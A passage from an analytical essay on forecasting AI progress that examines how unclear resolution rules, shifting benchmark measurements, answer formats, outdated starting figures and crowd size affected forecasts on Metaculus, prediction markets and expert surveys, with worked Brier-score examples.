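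Under clear rules, a forecaster who says 80% expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under the unclear rules, the best possible forecast is 57%, and its expected score is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If a forecaster overlooks the problem and still says 80%, the squared difference between 0.80 and 0.57 raises the expected score to about 0.30. More than half of the increase from 0.16 to 0.30 comes from the added uncertainty, which forecasters can't remove by knowing more about AI.

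Only forecasts more confident than 80% can produce a large miss. If the event is 95% likely, the same rules give a 67% chance of "yes", so a crowd that says 95% will have a large miss a third of the time instead of one time in 20. For a crowd that says 5%, the chance of a large miss rises only from 5% to 8%. Criteria that reject many true events therefore mainly increase large misses for crowds that expect fast progress. The values of s and f are only illustrative, and different ones would change the size of the effect.

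### Terms left open

In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 solved 84.3% of the MATH benchmark with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The official record at the end of June, set without such a tool, was 69.6%. The difference is 0.85 in log-odds, which is larger than the crowd's error on most of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey.

Whether the higher score counted depended on which question a forecaster had answered. A comment from early 2022 on one Metaculus question about MATH ruled out calculators, but the text of another question apparently didn't mention them. One of the benchmark's creators defended the restriction because many contest problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand possible answers, and because the human scores used for comparison came from people without calculators. The same person didn't object to calculators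 on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them. The argument is sensible, but a forecaster who had read only the question could not have known which rule would apply.

The record of 69.6% also depended on the question's rule about training data. The same paper described a method that scored about 10 points higher but didn't qualify because it used data the rule did not allow.

The 2016 survey of researchers asked when tasks would be "feasible", whether or not any lab chose to attempt them, and nobody can observe what a lab could have done. Because a task may have been feasible even if no lab publicly achieved it, Levermore considered his count of publicly met milestones conservative.

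His range of 7 to 15 milestones includes the roughly 9 that the researchers expected. They expected slightly too much progress if the true count was 7, and far too little if it was 15. The word "feasible" is vague enough to support either conclusion.

### Measurements that change before the deadline

A clear question can become unclear after it is written. The AI Digest survey's question on persuasion became unclear in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the category a few months after the survey closed.

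After the large revision in July 2025, OSWorld's designers updated another 10% of the task instructions, and about 10% of the tasks use live data from the web, according to Epoch AI. The same system can therefore score differently at different times. Epoch AI also corrected the result that decided the forecast, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the crowd's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

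On FrontierMath, different organizations measured the starting and final scores. OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved roughly 25% of the problems, and the survey gave respondents a figure based on OpenAI's tests. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. The record rose by 22 points on Epoch AI's measurements alone, compared with about 16 if the starting score comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI had also measured the final score and again reported about 6 points more than Epoch AI, the result would have been around 47%, and the median forecast of 40% would look too low instead of almost exactly right. Whether a forecast looks accurate can therefore depend on who runs the test, although two scores for one model are weak evidence that the gap is constant.

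Sometimes a result covers only part of a test. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from five of the seven tasks. The average over all seven would have been 0.81 if the system had scored 0 on the other two, or 1.53 if those two had the highest score limits and the system had reached both. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap of 0.03 between the forecast and the result makes the crowd look more precise than the measurement allows.

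### One Olympiad result under several rules

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced experimental models that had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for a gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute counted the result as a "yes" in its 2022 tournament, where both groups' forecasts were far off. Similar questions on other platforms had stricter rules.

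Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system, and the two companies' models were not open source. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some people outside the lab had been able to run the model, and it resolved "no" within days of the announcements.

Polymarket's question for 2025 was whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of the year, but its rules required confirmation from one of two contests for AI systems, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. The Grand Challenge required systems to be open source before the IMO began. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the trades, shows a million dollars in volume and final trades at 0.1 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar on "yes". Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this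 year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the other contest.

| Question | Condition beyond a gold-medal score | After the July 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | None that excluded the results | Resolved "yes" |
| Manifold | Outsiders can run the model | Resolved "no" |
| Metaculus | Open-source system | Stayed open |
| Polymarket, as recorded by Struct | Confirmation by one of two AI contests | "Yes" traded at 0.1 cents |

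A forecaster who gave AI a 2% chance of gold would therefore have been far off in the tournament but scored extremely well on Manifold's question.

The next year's market, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, gives an estimate of s, though a rough one because people had traded only about $10,000 on it. The market used the same two contests as its sources. In July 2026, official graders gave perfect scores to systems from two Chinese companies, but afterwards traders still gave "yes" only a 15% to 22% chance. The event had already happened in the ordinary sense, so p was 1 and the formula reduces to P(yes) = s. Traders therefore thought there was only about a one-in-five chance that the result would count under the rules.

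Strict conditions can make a crowd look too fast even when the capability arrives on time. In October 2024, the Metaculus crowd's median date for open-source gold was July 2026, and the middle half of its forecast ran from March 2025 to October 2028. As a forecast of the capability alone, that median looks a year too slow. If an open-source system had needed until 2027 to match the result, the same median would look too fast. A crowd that had predicted the capability to the month but ignored the open-source condition would then look about two years too fast.

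#### The same contest in computing

Metaculus seems to have been more lenient about the equivalent programming contest. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about the International Olympiad in Informatics. The crowd's date was November 28, 2025, and the question resolved to February 3, 2025. The Olympiad takes place in summer, so the system can't have won a live contest then. Metaculus most likely accepted a test on problems from an earlier year.

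The list of related questions beside qumeric's also suggests that the open-source condition confused people. In late November 2025, the crowd still put a quarter of its probability for open-source gold in mathematics before July 15, 2025, even though that date had passed four months earlier and the question was still open. Some forecasters may have believed that the July results should count, and others may have left old forecasts in place.

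#### A bet that needed clarifying

In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* published predictions by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads up to 2025 could win gold at it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky called the IMO Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open source "the sort of foolish little real-world obstacle" that could turn a real success into a "no". He instead forecast the technical capability, with a deadline at the end of 2025.

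Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged a success, so traders had to guess what each would accept. Early in 2025, they argued about whether OpenAI's new o3-mini model would count if it solved the 2024 problems, which predated it. Some thought it would, because the end-of-year deadline seemed to allow tests on earlier Olympiads. Others cited the phrase "built before the IMO", since a newer model might have seen the solutions in training. According to Manifold, Christiano ended the argument by saying he would judge only the 2025 contest.

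He later posted a much longer set of conditions. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, it would get no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He said his probability would have been 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and far higher if success on any past Olympiad, at any time, had counted.

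### Markets on the best AI model

Polymarket and Kalshi run monthly markets on which AI model is best. Both use Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on the models' answers. But Polymarket asks which company will own the top model, while Kalshi offers contracts on individual models.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists Kalshi's and Polymarket's results for the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026. In 12 of those months, Kalshi's winning model belonged to Polymarket's winning company. In the other three months, July, September and October 2026, every contract Kalshi listed settled "no", while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and on Google once. Someone who correctly expected Anthropic to lead in July and bet on every Claude model Kalshi listed would have lost every bet.

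Smaller differences in the rules can also make the two markets resolve differently. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, and they break ties differently. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the August 2025 rules, which settled ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names.

That August market, which drew $7.5 million in trading and 3,467 comments, resolved in favor of Google. Yet CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 had taken first place on the leaderboard across all categories. The market used scores with "style control" off, meaning they were not adjusted for answer length and formatting. This probably explains the difference, though the ranking could also have changed before the check on August 31. For September, Polymarket also had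 a market that used the adjusted scores, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*.

These rules are all specific, but people may forecast the question in the title, which asks about the "best" model, while the outcome depends on what a particular table shows at a particular hour.

A title also caused a dispute over bets on *Time* magazine's Person of the Year for 2025. The magazine chose the "Architects of AI", and both platforms ruled that bets on "AI" had lost, even though those bettors had correctly predicted the subject of the cover. 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year* reports that people had spent more than $6 million on the "AI" option on Polymarket alone, and that many were furious. Because the question concerned an editorial choice, it isn't evidence of how well crowds predict AI's abilities.

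### Questions that never get an outcome

Annulling a question prevents a wrong ruling, but it also removes the forecast from the record. The AI Digest survey lost one of its 11 questions this way. Eleven questions are too few to estimate a general annulment rate, and the main reviews of Metaculus' AI questions don't include a rate for comparison because they scored only questions with outcomes.

Annulling even one question can affect the verdict on a small set. The median forecast on the annulled question about OpenAI's persuasion rating was 40%, and the other three forecasts about its ratings had an average Brier score of 0.26. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, the average over all four would have been 0.28 if it had raised the rating and 0.23 if it had left the rating alone. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, so it is unknown whether the crowd would have done better or worse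 than that.

Annulment also changes the best forecast, because only questions with an outcome receive a score. Suppose an event is 80% likely, and organizers annul the question 30% of the time if it happens and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Of all cases, 56% end in "yes" and 19% in "no", so the best forecast is 0.56 / 0.75, or about 75%. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.19 on the questions that aren't annulled. When organizers instead ruled "no" on 30% of true events, the expected score was 0.30. The rules are about as unclear in both cases, but annulment keeps most of the resulting error out of the score.

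Annulled questions may also have been unusually hard to forecast. Organizers annul questions when something happens that the writer didn't foresee, and the crowd may not have foreseen it either. Suppose a crowd would have had large misses on 30 of 100 questions, and organizers annul ten questions, six of which would have been large misses. The recorded rate of large misses would then be 24 out of 90, or 27%, instead of 30%. If annulments mostly removed easy questions, the record would overstate the rate.

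Whether a question is voided can depend on the platform as much as the wording. In December 2024, Manifold annulled a sweepstakes version of its Olympiad market because the criteria weren't good enough, while the play-money version stayed open. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes a case outside AI where traders bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She danced on stage, which Polymarket ruled was a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

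Other questions stay unresolved after they are due. In 2021, when only 64 of Metaculus' AI questions had usable outcomes, the person who wrote many of the others promised to resolve up to 40 that were overdue. Eighteen months later, this hadn't happened. A single overdue question can matter in a small sample. At that time, the crowd had given each of five date questions at least a 75% chance of having resolved by then, but only two had. Commenters thought a third question should have resolved too. Two out of five suggests an overconfident crowd, but three out of five is much weaker evidence of overconfidence.

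### Were the worst misses on unclear questions?

Most of the questions with large errors had clear rules for deciding the outcome. Forecasters' largest error on MATH was about a published score that nobody disputed. The worst forecasts in the AI Progress tournament were about chip prices, share prices and leaderboard records, all of which had public figures. In the 2025 survey, the largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which had none of the measurement problems of OSWorld, FrontierMath or RE-Bench.

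Survey respondents' 80% ranges contained the result 83% of the time on the three benchmarks with measurement problems and 73% of the time on the other four questions (SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, revenue and public concern). If anything, the forecasters did better where the measurement was less clear.

That difference depends on how one classifies the revenue question, which a few respondents seem to have misread. If it counts as unclear, about 77% of the ranges contained the result in one group and 78% in the other. Neither comparison shows any sign of a large effect, but with only seven outcomes, neither can rule out a moderate one.

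The clearest exception is the survey's question on OpenAI's rating for weapons risks, where the wording probably contributed to the error. The higher rating required a model either to help experts develop a new kind of threat or to help people with basic training create a threat, so doubting the first was not enough to justify a low forecast.

Forecasters could read that "or", the word "feasible" and the open-source condition before they made their forecasts, so they could have allowed for them. OpenAI's removal of a risk category, OSWorld's new tasks and the partial test on RE-Bench came after the survey closed, so nobody could have used them to predict which forecasts would go wrong.

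## The answer format and the figures shown to forecasters

A question with clear rules can still produce a bad forecast if the answer format doesn't let people enter what they believe, or if the background information gives them a wrong starting figure. A randomized experiment found that people forecast differently when asked for a date than when asked for a probability. The evidence for the other effects is weaker because forecasters and analysts inferred them afterwards.

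### Limits on the answer

In Hypermind's 2021 contest, each forecaster drew a single curve, and the website limited the curve's width (its standard deviation) on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who later helped write the AI Digest survey, ran into this limit on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% range would have included the result. He didn't reach the limit on MATH. He would have given high MATH scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, but he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

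The size of the two misses supports his estimates. The MMLU result was 10.4 points above the crowd's median, so a bell curve centered on that median needs a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points for its 90% range to include the result. On MATH the gap was 37.6 points, which requires a standard deviation of about 23 points. A bell curve that wide, centered on 12.7%, has 29% of its probability below zero.

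Raising the limit would therefore have done little to improve the MATH forecast. Forecasters needed to combine curves, as they can on Metaculus, to show that the record would probably stay low but might jump. For example, a forecaster could put 85% of the probability near a score of 12% and spread the rest evenly between 20% and 80%. That gives about a 7% chance of a score above the actual result of 50.3%, so the result would fall inside a 90% range, although the forecast would still miss by a lot.

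But probably few forecasters would have drawn such a curve, since Samotsvety's forecasters had no limit on width and still expected much slower progress.

A limit on each person's curve narrows the crowd forecast less than it narrows the individual curves, because people disagree about where the center should be. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty. In such a crowd, halving the width of every individual curve would narrow the average of the curves by only about a fifth.

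Hypermind's second round, in 2022, can be roughly compared with Metaculus, which had no such limit and asked the same questions that summer. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* recalled that the limit had "massively constrained some predictions" in Hypermind's round. Metaculus's forecast for MMLU comfortably included the result, while Hypermind's did not. But Hypermind's median was also 14 points too low, which a limit on width doesn't explain. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. The platforms also had different users, and Hypermind's forecasts closed about a month after the Metaculus forecasts he used, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the limit.

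The same participant suspected that Hypermind's charts had lowered some forecasts by showing the current record. That could explain a low median, but nobody tested it by hiding the record from some forecasters.

#### Answer options that are too broad

Some markets offer a few ranges instead of a probability curve. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* copied a question from the AI Digest survey, and its highest option covered scores from 30% to 100%. At one point traders gave that option an 89% probability. The result, 40.7%, fell within the range, but the traders' probabilities showed almost nothing about how far above 30% the score would be.

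Manifold opened a second market under the same title with narrower options, explaining that AI had already exceeded expectations on the benchmark. At one point its traders gave 57% to scores below 35%, 16% to 35–40%, and 9% to 40–45%, the range that contained the result. The log score for that 9% is −2.41, compared with −0.12 for the first market's 89%. The prices come from different times, but the scores differ mostly because a wide range is easier to hit.

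The narrower options also make it unclear whether the traders made a large error. They gave the winning option less than a 10% chance, which would be a large error on a yes/no question. But they put about 74% of their probability below 40.7%, so the result would not be surprising on a numeric question.

### Asking for a date or a probability

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included an experiment on wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes two logically equivalent question formats. Half of the researchers gave dates for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set periods, such as ten years. Each researcher saw four randomly chosen tasks out of 32, and at least 24 researchers considered each task.

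The two halves of the researchers often gave inconsistent answers. One half was asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and the median answer was ten years. The other half was asked for the chance of this within ten years, and the median answer was 27.5%.

The same thing happened with a question about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away. The other version was meant to ask for the probability within 50 years, but a typing error changed this to 40, so the two answers can be compared directly. The median probability was 30%.

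Grace and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for respondents' region, gender, seniority and citations. They estimated that people asked for dates expected such machines about 29% sooner, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 49%. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

#### How consistent the effect is

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) states that people consistently gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities rather than dates. Levermore checked ten tasks and disagreed, finding that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts on five, the same on three and earlier on two. One of his five, transcribing speech, should count as earlier, since researchers gave it a 65% chance within ten years when asked for probabilities and a median date of exactly ten years when asked for dates.

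The full results show why the two accounts differ. The table compares the chances of success within ten years implied by the two groups' answers.

| Median when asked for a date | Tasks | Asking for a probability gave a later forecast | No conflict | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 10 years | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| More than 10 years | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
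| All | 32 | 22 | 6 | 4 |

Asking for dates rather than probabilities had a mixed effect on forecasts for tasks with a median of ten years, which made up most of Levermore's sample. For tasks that researchers expected sooner, asking for dates always produced earlier forecasts. For example, people asked for dates gave AI a 90% chance of being able to classify images of unfamiliar objects within 6.5 years, while people asked for probabilities gave it only a 50% chance within ten years.

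Chance may have exaggerated the pattern in the first row, because a task is more likely to be in that row if the people who happened to give dates for it were unusually optimistic. But the same effect should make forecasts in the probability format seem earlier for the most distant tasks, and they were earlier for only one of the four.

#### What the format does to the record

These differences are large enough to change whether the survey as a whole looks accurate. Adding up the chances for all 32 tasks gives about 18 feasible within ten years from the date answers and about 13 from the probability answers. The ten years ended in mid-2026. Levermore had already counted ten milestones by February 2023, and AI has since mastered research mathematics, so 13 is probably too low.

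Levermore scored only the date answers, because none of the fixed periods in the probability format had ended by 2023. For the ten milestones he judged AI to have met, the date format's ten-year chances give a Brier score of about 0.15, against 0.26 for the probability format. This doesn't show that the date format is better, because all ten events happened, so whichever format gave higher probabilities was bound to score better. That format would score worse on tasks that AI still couldn't do.

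The answer format can also determine whether a result counts as a large miss. For proving publishable theorems, the people asked for dates gave a 10% chance by 2026, so AI's success that year was a borderline case. The people asked for probabilities gave a 5% chance within ten years, so the same success was a clear large miss for their forecast.

Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

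#### Two versions of human-level AI

The survey also varied whether it asked about tasks or occupations. Some researchers estimated when machines could do every task. Others first estimated when AI could do four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when machines could do every occupation.

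Alexander reports the resulting dates as 2061 for every task and 2138 for every occupation. The second date should not be later than the first, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace's team calculated both dates from an average of the respondents' probability curves. The plain medians, 40 and 90 years, are closer together but contradict each other in the same way. The median probability for a date 20 years away was 10% for every task and 0.01% for every occupation, a thousandfold difference.

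In the experiment, one series of questions led to much later dates than the other. The experiment can't separate the effect of the final wording from the effect of first thinking about surgeons and the last surviving job. Neither question has resolved, but the two forecasts can't both be well calibrated.

### Wrong starting figures

Many surveys give respondents a recent figure before asking them to forecast a future one. At least four of the starting figures in the AI Digest survey were outdated or came from a different kind of test. The table compares them with better figures from Epoch AI and from Binksmith and colleagues.

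| Question | Figure respondents saw | Better figure | Forecasts compared with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | Too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, after o3 | 71.7% | 62% | Too high |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | Too high |

In all four cases, the forecasts were wrong in the same direction as the figure. If the two were unrelated, all four would match about one time in 16, and all four would match or all four would differ about one time in eight. The pattern suggests a link, but the same people answered all four questions, and no respondents saw corrected figures.

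On Cybench, OpenAI's o1 model had already scored 45% in a test by the US AI Safety Institute, but the survey's organizers didn't know this. The median forecast implied a log-odds gain of 1.11 from 35%. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of about 71% and reduced the error from 20 points to 11.

SWE-bench Verified is a less certain case. The 71.7% for o3 was its best result from five attempts at each problem, but the survey's rules allowed only one. The best qualifying score in December 2024 was 62%. The crowd's median forecast of 88% was 1.06 above o3's score in log-odds, and adding the same gain to 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual 80.9%. But early respondents saw a figure of 55%, and some reasoned from it, so the median combines forecasts made from different starting points.

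#### How much of the revenue error this explains

The survey's revenue figure combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly expected to reach by the end of the year, and $0.1 billion for xAI in November. Tripling, the high end of what many respondents expected, gives the following forecasts:

- from the survey's figure: 3 × $4.7 billion = $14.1 billion
- from the year-end figure: 3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion.

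The actual result was $30.4 billion. Correcting the starting figure removes $5.1 billion of the $16.3 billion error, or 31%. The other $11.2 billion comes from misjudging growth, which was 4.75-fold.

That split depends on which mistake one corrects first. Applying the actual growth to the survey's figure gives $22.3 billion, so the starting figure accounts for the remaining $8.1 billion, or half of the error. Using ratios gives the same split in either order. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth by a factor of 1.58, so the starting figure accounts for 40% of the error on a logarithmic scale.

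Respondents could have corrected much of this themselves, because the survey gave the date of each figure. OpenAI's revenue had 16 months to grow from August 2024 to the end of 2025. If it tripled every 12 months, it would grow by a factor of 4.3 over that period, to $15.6 billion. Adding the other two companies' revenue gives about $18.9 billion, nearly the same as tripling the correct year-end figure.

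Some respondents may not have multiplied the starting figure. The survey also included OpenAI's projection that it would earn $11.6 billion in 2025. Adding that projection to three times the figures for Anthropic and xAI gives $14.9 billion, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. If many respondents reasoned this way, a better starting figure would have changed their forecasts less than the calculation suggests.

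#### FrontierMath after o3

Binksmith and colleagues report that the median forecast made before o3 was below that model's score of 24%. Epoch AI put the gap between this median and the final result at around 30%, which must therefore mean percentage points. That puts the median at about 11% before o3 and 51% after it.

The median forecast rose by 40 points after the record rose by 22. In log-odds, the median moved about four-fifths as far as the record, so forecasters adjusted strongly but expected somewhat less progress from the new starting point than they had from the old one.

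People chose when to answer, so this comparison only resembles an experiment. The news about o3 could also have changed their forecasts even if they didn't look at the survey's figure. In discussing RE-Bench, where the record hardly changed, Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts were generally more bullish after the announcement. So the news itself probably explains part of the increase on FrontierMath.

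### Questions about other people's views

Some questions ask forecasters to predict what other people will say. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match when surveyed at the end of that year. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid".

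The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that the expected share of a vote isn't a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share b to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is then:

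share = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If p is 23%, a is 85% and b is 20%, the expert should answer 35%. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answers 23%, they think the chance of rapid progress is only about 5%. The answer equals p for every value of p only if the expert thinks the whole panel will always judge correctly.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The panel uses squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, here 35%. Under absolute error, it would be the median, which is 20% in this example because progress probably won't be rapid. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out, especially since the question was three and a half pages long and mostly described the scenarios.

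The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new description is accurate, but it doesn't correct the answers of forecasters who misread the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it, and nobody knows how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of the share of panelists they expected to choose "rapid".

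The institute chose the unusual format because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Counting the panel's votes will give a clear outcome for scoring the forecasts.

The three scenarios also restricted the answers. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Forecasters who expected less progress had no lower option, so a vote for "slow" could mean that the forecaster thought the scenario was about right or far too optimistic.

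## How many people forecast, who they were and what they were paid

Several of the largest errors on AI questions came from crowds of dozens or hundreds of people. Nobody has measured whether crowds of fewer than about 20 do worse on such questions.

### Crowd size on AI questions

Prieto found no correlation between a question's log score in the AI Progress tournament and either the number of forecasts or the number of people who made them. The questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, so the tournament had no small crowds to compare. Prieto thought 25 people was probably already past the point where adding more makes much difference.

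Some of Metaculus' other AI questions drew far less interest. In the 2021 review of the site's AI questions, the median number of forecasts a quarter of the way through a question's life was 12 in a separate AI section of the site and 39 for the other AI questions. One person can enter several forecasts, so the number of people may have been lower. The review scored both groups together, so it can't show whether the questions with fewer forecasts were forecast less accurately.

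The early Metaculus series also ran in a separate section, probably the same one as the tournament, and its forecasters scored better than the tournament's. The two sets of questions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that having few forecasters made the forecasts much less accurate.

The analyst who criticized Metaculus' AI record in 2023 also calculated how Brier scores varied with 17 question features. Over the 33 resolved yes/no questions labeled "artificial intelligence", the correlation with the number of forecasters was 0.07, so questions with more forecasters had very slightly worse scores. With so few questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Questions with that label averaged 105 forecasters, compared with 88 across the site, so low turnout is unlikely to explain why the crowd scored worse on AI than on other subjects.

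In the same analysis, accuracy was worse on questions with more updating. For AI questions, the correlation between the Brier score and the total movement of the forecast was 0.28, which could easily be chance. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.36 with a related measure, how far the crowd moved beyond what its growing certainty would justify. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in 25, or roughly once among the 17 features.

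Across 1,374 questions on all subjects, the correlation between bad scores and total movement was 0.26, too strong to be chance. However, surprising news could cause both.

### What a larger crowd can correct

Suppose everyone who forecasts a benchmark score shares the same error, the bias, and each person also has an individual error with standard deviation σ. The individual errors overlap somewhat, because people read the same news, so any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is:

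bias² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the last term depends on the number of people. It comes from independent errors, which partly cancel out in an average. The table uses a σ of 10 points and a ρ of 0.3.

| Number of forecasters | Squared error with a bias of 15 points | Squared error with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 100 |
| 5 | 269 | 44 |
| 12 | 261 | 36 |
| 50 | 256 | 31 |
| 400 | 255 | 30 |

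With a bias of 15 points, increasing the crowd from 12 people to 400 lowers the typical error (the square root of these figures) from 16.2 points to 16.0. Even with no bias, the error only falls from 6.0 points to 5.5.

*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes a theorem that breaks down the same error differently. The crowd's squared error equals the average person's squared error minus the diversity of the forecasts. In the example with bias, the average person's squared error is 325 and the diversity among 12 people is 64, so the crowd's squared error is 261. Adding more people can never reduce the error by more than 70 in total, because averaging doesn't cancel an error that everyone shares.

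The formula also explains why Prieto could have found no effect of crowd size even if larger crowds are more accurate. With a bias of 15, going from 25 to 100 forecasters lowers the squared error by less than 1%, too small a change to detect in 69 questions.

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 345 people answered the question on Cybench and 317 answered the one on revenue, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench and about half the actual figure for revenue. A thousand more respondents with the same assumptions would hardly have changed either median, because neither a median nor an average removes an error that respondents share.

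### Evidence from other Metaculus questions

On a wider range of subjects, larger crowds seem to forecast somewhat better. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* covers 626 resolved yes/no questions with horizons of less than a year, and scores the crowd a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, although the 95% confidence interval, from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, just includes no effect.

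If that estimate is right, going from 8 people to 128 improves the score by 0.048, about the difference between perfectly calibrated forecasts of 73% and 82%. But people choose which questions to answer. If they prefer easy ones, popular questions will have better scores even if the extra forecasters don't improve the forecasts.

To get around this, Rethink Priorities also followed individual questions as their crowds grew. On 163 questions that eventually had between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average Brier score was 0.236 with two people, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Most of the improvement came between two and eight people. The author concluded that he would now trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30.

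This comparison has a different flaw, which Prieto also raised about work on Metaculus crowd sizes. Crowds grow over time, so the 32nd forecaster has usually seen more news than the second. The score would therefore improve even if one well-informed person had kept revising a single forecast.

Another analyst tried to separate the two effects by drawing thousands of random samples of different sizes from the people who had answered the same question. Larger samples scored better, and the variation in scores fell sharply until samples reached about 30 people. This method doesn't fully remove the effect of time, because a sample of five will often include nobody who forecast recently, which almost never happens with a sample of 100. The analyst thought the method probably overstated the benefit of adding people.

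Rethink Priorities found little sign that later forecasters on Metaculus just copy the existing median to collect points. Copying should have narrowed the spread of forecasts as more people joined a question, but the middle half of the forecasts covered about 21 percentage points when a question had eight forecasters and about the same when it had 32.

None of these analyses reports separate results for AI questions, and even the general evidence on small crowds is limited. In Rethink Priorities' breakdown by crowd size, only 44 questions had fewer than 16 forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) collected forecasts from small groups of superforecasters, with an average of eight per question and sometimes only three. It also collected forecasts from 500 members of the public, about 50 per question. The two groups differ in both skill and size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

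### Experts and superforecasters

Who takes part could matter more than how many do, because different groups may have different shared errors. Under the formula, five forecasters with a bias of 10 points have an expected squared error of 144, while 200 forecasters with a bias of 15 points have one of 255. If the biases were equal, the larger group would have the lower expected error.

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the four highlighted AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

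The questions about climate technology help reconcile the two results. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. It is therefore hard to credit their better AI forecasts entirely to knowledge of AI, because a more optimistic group that knew no more about it than the superforecasters would also have done better on those four outcomes.

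Some basic competence helps, since a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

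Steinhardt, who had commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, also judged in 2023 that the tournament's AI experts were doing better than its superforecasters on MATH and MMLU. This surprised him, because the experts he had talked to informally before Minerva had expected even less progress than Hypermind's forecasters. He suggested that experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be better at forecasting than other experts, and that people may think harder about a written forecast with a small reward than about a casual remark.

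#### People who expect AI to transform the world soon

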